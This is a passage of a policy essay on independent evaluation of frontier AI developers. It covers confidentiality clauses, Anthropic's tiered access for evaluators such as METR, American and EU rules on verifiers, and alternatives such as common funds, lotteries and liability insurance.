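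Both developers disputed the account of the talks. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not describe all of its discussions accurately. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. For firms new to the work, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while those firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports. It normally redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

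These replies are compatible with much of what Reuters reported. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The effect of such a clause depends largely on what counts as confidential. The evaluator could still publish nearly everything of public interest if the term covered only customer records and source code. But if it covered everything the evaluator learned inside the company, the developer could block most of a report without a formal right to approve it, and OpenAI's promise not to approve the full text would limit its control much less than it seems to.

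An evaluator's right to disclose that its report was redacted helps readers only a little. If a report said "OpenAI made major redactions to this chapter," readers would learn that evidence was missing but not whether it was reassuring. They learn more if the evaluator can also say whether the redactions affected its conclusions and whether it thought they were justified, as METR did in its review of Anthropic's first sabotage report.

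### The case for keeping secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit what evaluators publish. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, and a competitor who learned how one company did it could save months of failed experiments. A company can't undo the leak of a training method the way it can replace leaked passwords. Evaluators also move between companies. According to Reuters, developers fear that people who work inside one of them could take what they learn to another, even without meaning to. For example, an engineer who knows that a design failed at Anthropic would find it hard to recommend it to OpenAI in good faith.

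Secrets may also be easier to steal from evaluators than from developers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key in March that let them run publicly available models, and that other attackers had later probed its systems. After an investigation with security consultants, METR believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information. Large companies suffer such attacks too, but an evaluator that holds secrets from several competing developers is an attractive target, and one break-in might expose all of those secrets. A leak could harm the public as well as the developers whose secrets were taken, because it could benefit a less careful developer or a hostile government.

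Technology companies routinely bar contractors from sharing confidential information, and contractors accept this. Developers could reasonably object to giving evaluators more freedom to disclose what they learn than the accountants and lawyers who also see their records. As long as access is voluntary, a developer that is worried about disclosure can refuse to grant it.

Some secrecy can therefore improve monitoring. In an invented example, an evaluator with no duty of confidentiality gets only ordinary access to a model, finds 30 per cent of serious problems and publishes all of those it finds, for a monitoring quality of 0.3. If it agrees to narrow redactions in return for inside access, it might find 60 per cent and publish 90 per cent of those, for a quality of 0.54. If it lets the developer approve everything it publishes, it might get even better access and find 70 per cent, but publish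 only 40 per cent of those, for a quality of 0.28. There can therefore be a sound case for protecting secrets that does not justify giving the developer a veto.

Developers can also protect secrets without controlling the report. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes arrangements for internal auditors that would also suit outside ones. The company could let auditors read sensitive files only in a secure room, limit how long they keep access or how much they can retrieve, and reserve the most sensitive material for a few people. These measures slow an evaluator down but do not stop it from publishing a conclusion.

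Some of the measures under discussion would hinder evaluators more. Reuters reports that developers might have their own employees watch embedded teams at work, and might bar embedded evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. Staff are unlikely to speak freely to an evaluator with a colleague in the room, especially after OpenAI dismissed its main technical contact with METR. A ban on working at two companies would reduce the risk of leaks, but it would also make developers harder to compare and leave fewer experts available from an already small supply. A waiting period before an evaluator moves to a competitor might protect most of the same secrets.

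The hardest cases are when the secret itself is evidence of danger, such as a design that hides more of a model's reasoning. The evaluator can see the design in a secure room, but someone must still decide how much the evaluator can tell the public.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it is developing three tiers of access with different rights to publish, Reuters reported. The tiers would partly address these problems.

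| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Known member |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Information for one narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object in public | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier | METR |

In the third tier, Anthropic has no veto and can redact only narrow categories of information, such as details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can describe the kind of information removed and publicly dispute the redaction, as long as it does not reveal the information itself. The day before the announcement, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and quick publication. METR promised in a statement carried by NDTV that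 its report would describe the limits of its work.

These terms are much better than the ones METR had for its November report on the speed of Anthropic's research, when Anthropic could remove any non-public information. A category such as model architecture would probably not cover all of those cuts. But METR's embedded team has not yet published a report that Anthropic would dislike, so nobody knows how broadly the company will interpret its categories.

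The first tier is more worrying because an evaluator that wants to move up has an incentive to please the company it is judging, whether or not either side intends this. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Anthropic has a fair reason to begin cautiously with an evaluator that has not yet shown it can keep secrets or understand the company's systems. But the incentive would be weaker if someone other than Anthropic decided on promotion, or if promotion depended only on how well the evaluator had protected confidential information.

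Anthropic described its partnerships other than METR's, including the one with Faculty, as being at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Faculty, which Anthropic pays and does other business with, therefore has less freedom to publish than METR, which works unpaid. Until that changes, a favourable report from Faculty warrants particular caution.

### Laws, bills and the White House accord

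Evaluators would depend less on a developer's goodwill if a law settled who selects them and what they can see. But most rules that governments have adopted or proposed let the developer choose the evaluator.

| Rule | Who selects and pays | What it provides | What the developer gains or faces | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Independent assessments in certain situations; assurance about risk management for the board | The board becomes responsible for overseeing the risks | In use; companies choose whether to sign |
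| FRONTIER Act, US Congress | The developer, from licensed verifiers | Audits of risk management, with reports to federal overseers | The largest developers must hire a verifier | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| SB 813, California | The developer | Standards from a private body that the attorney general accredits | A shield from some lawsuits if it meets the standards | Reports conflict |
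| Connecticut's AI law | The developer | A trial in which the state may approve up to five verifiers | Certification helps in court, without full protection | Enacted in spring 2026 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Not specified | A pledge to use an outside auditor or evaluator | No legal penalty | Signed in September 2026; voluntary |

The information on the American bills and Connecticut's law comes mainly from AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. AI Frontiers wrote that SB 813 had failed in this year's session, but Gizmodo later reported that the bill had been signed. Virginia has gone less far than Connecticut, asking a state commission to study the idea of licensed verifiers.

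The EU Code of Practice elaborates on the EU's AI Act for companies that make general-purpose models. Koivula and Tlaie note that it sets out situations in which a developer needs an independent assessment. It also requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages its gravest risks adequately. Gomez and colleagues explain that the company can choose whether its own staff or outsiders do this work. Its own staff are less likely to leak secrets, but their careers depend on the company they are checking. A board that receives an honest report could act on it quickly, since it has more power over managers than any evaluator has. But the board's main duty is to the company, so this arrangement does not solve the problem of harm to the public.

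The White House accord is a page long, and independent evaluation is one of its four measures. President Trump has called it "morally binding", but it does not specify how the reviews should work or give evaluators a right to see any documents. A developer could keep its promise by giving a friendly firm two weeks with one product and publishing a summary it had edited itself. The accord may still be useful as a public commitment that journalists and legislators can hold companies to.

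The FRONTIER Act would go furthest of the American proposals in the table, because it would require the largest developers to hire a verifier that reports to federal overseers. Once a finding reached those overseers, the developer could no longer keep it entirely to itself, even if it persuaded the verifier to publish little. In Gujarat, the auditors' reports went to the regulator in both groups, but this did not make the ordinary audits honest, because the plants still chose their auditors.

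### Licensed private verifiers

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act and similar laws want private organisations, rather than a government agency, to do most of the checking. The government would set the level of safety and license independent verification organisations, which would compete to certify developers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this approach "regulatory markets". Dean Ball has proposed his own version, which he compares to bank supervision, and the non-profit Fathom has turned it into model legislation.

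The main argument for private verifiers is that officials understand frontier AI less well than the people who build it, and that detailed rules go out of date quickly. A verifier could change its tests in weeks, while a legislature might need years. Competition would reward verifiers that find better methods. Fortune (2026) adds that most of the relevant experts now work for the developers. If the law created steady demand for verification, it could become a separate profession that attracts engineers, security researchers and eventually insurers.

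This is a reasonable answer to the shortage of evaluators. It also means that a government agency doesn't have to compete with AI companies for staff while paying public salaries. Stein and colleagues' proposal that public bodies carry out the most sensitive tests would have that problem.

AI Frontiers objects that competition rewards verifiers for pleasing their customers. If developers choose and pay their verifiers, a strict verifier loses business to a lenient one. Licensing is supposed to prevent this, because the government could withdraw the licence of a verifier that certified unsafe companies. But officials would have to notice the leniency, and the scheme is based on the premise that they find the technology hard to judge.

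Auditors in Gujarat held licences, could keep a client only for a limited time, risked severe penalties for a false report, and competed hard for work. Competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing it, and auditors concealed about two thirds of the violations. An AI licensing law that copied only those features could well produce the same result.

AI verifiers might be more honest than Gujarat's auditors because journalists and researchers would watch them much more closely and there would be far fewer of them. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors each have more reputation to lose in a market with only a few of them, though they add that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reporting reliably good. But an AI verifier might find it easier to be lenient without lying, because it can choose an easy test or describe a weak argument as adequate,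 while a Gujarat auditor had to invent a number.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

Legislators could keep private verifiers but change who picks them. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would select and pay assessors, much like the central fund in Gujarat. Each leading AI company would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this would be $10 million to $50 million per company. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, even $10 million would pay for up to ten audits at the second of their four levels of assurance.

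An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would have to rotate assessors after a set period, and assessors would get a protected way to report interference. The proposal's weak point is control of the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to help set it up. If developers could influence appointments to the fund's board, or threaten to stop paying, they would regain some of the power the fund is meant to take from them. Compulsory contributions would be safer than voluntary ones.

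Choosing assessors by lottery would also need changes for AI. There are few qualified teams, and a team that has just learned how a developer works should not have to leave after a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where learning about a client is expensive. Even a lottery among five approved verifiers, the most Connecticut's trial allows, would prevent a developer from always picking the most lenient one.

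The repeat readings would be the hardest part to copy. Pollution has a true level that a second team can measure with the same equipment ten days later. But two competent AI evaluators may disagree about whether a safety argument is sound, and nobody can say for certain which is right. A second team could still repeat a random fifth of the technical tests. Regulators could also give verifiers models with planted faults, as AuditBench did, and pay more to those who find the most. That would reward skill and effort at finding the kinds of faults people know how to plant, but not good judgement about a company's management.

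AI Frontiers prefers requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risks would have to pay for the resulting accidents, so it would have a strong reason to send strict inspectors and charge risky companies more. This gives the insurer a financial stake in being right, as the accuracy bonuses in Gujarat did for auditors. Insurance works best for accidents that are common enough for insurers to estimate and small enough for them to cover. Some insurers already exclude AI from their policies, and Koivula and Tlaie doubt that insurers can easily price risks that could affect the whole world at once. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a disaster loses no more if the disaster is even worse, so it has little reason to pay for inspections that would prevent only the largest harms.
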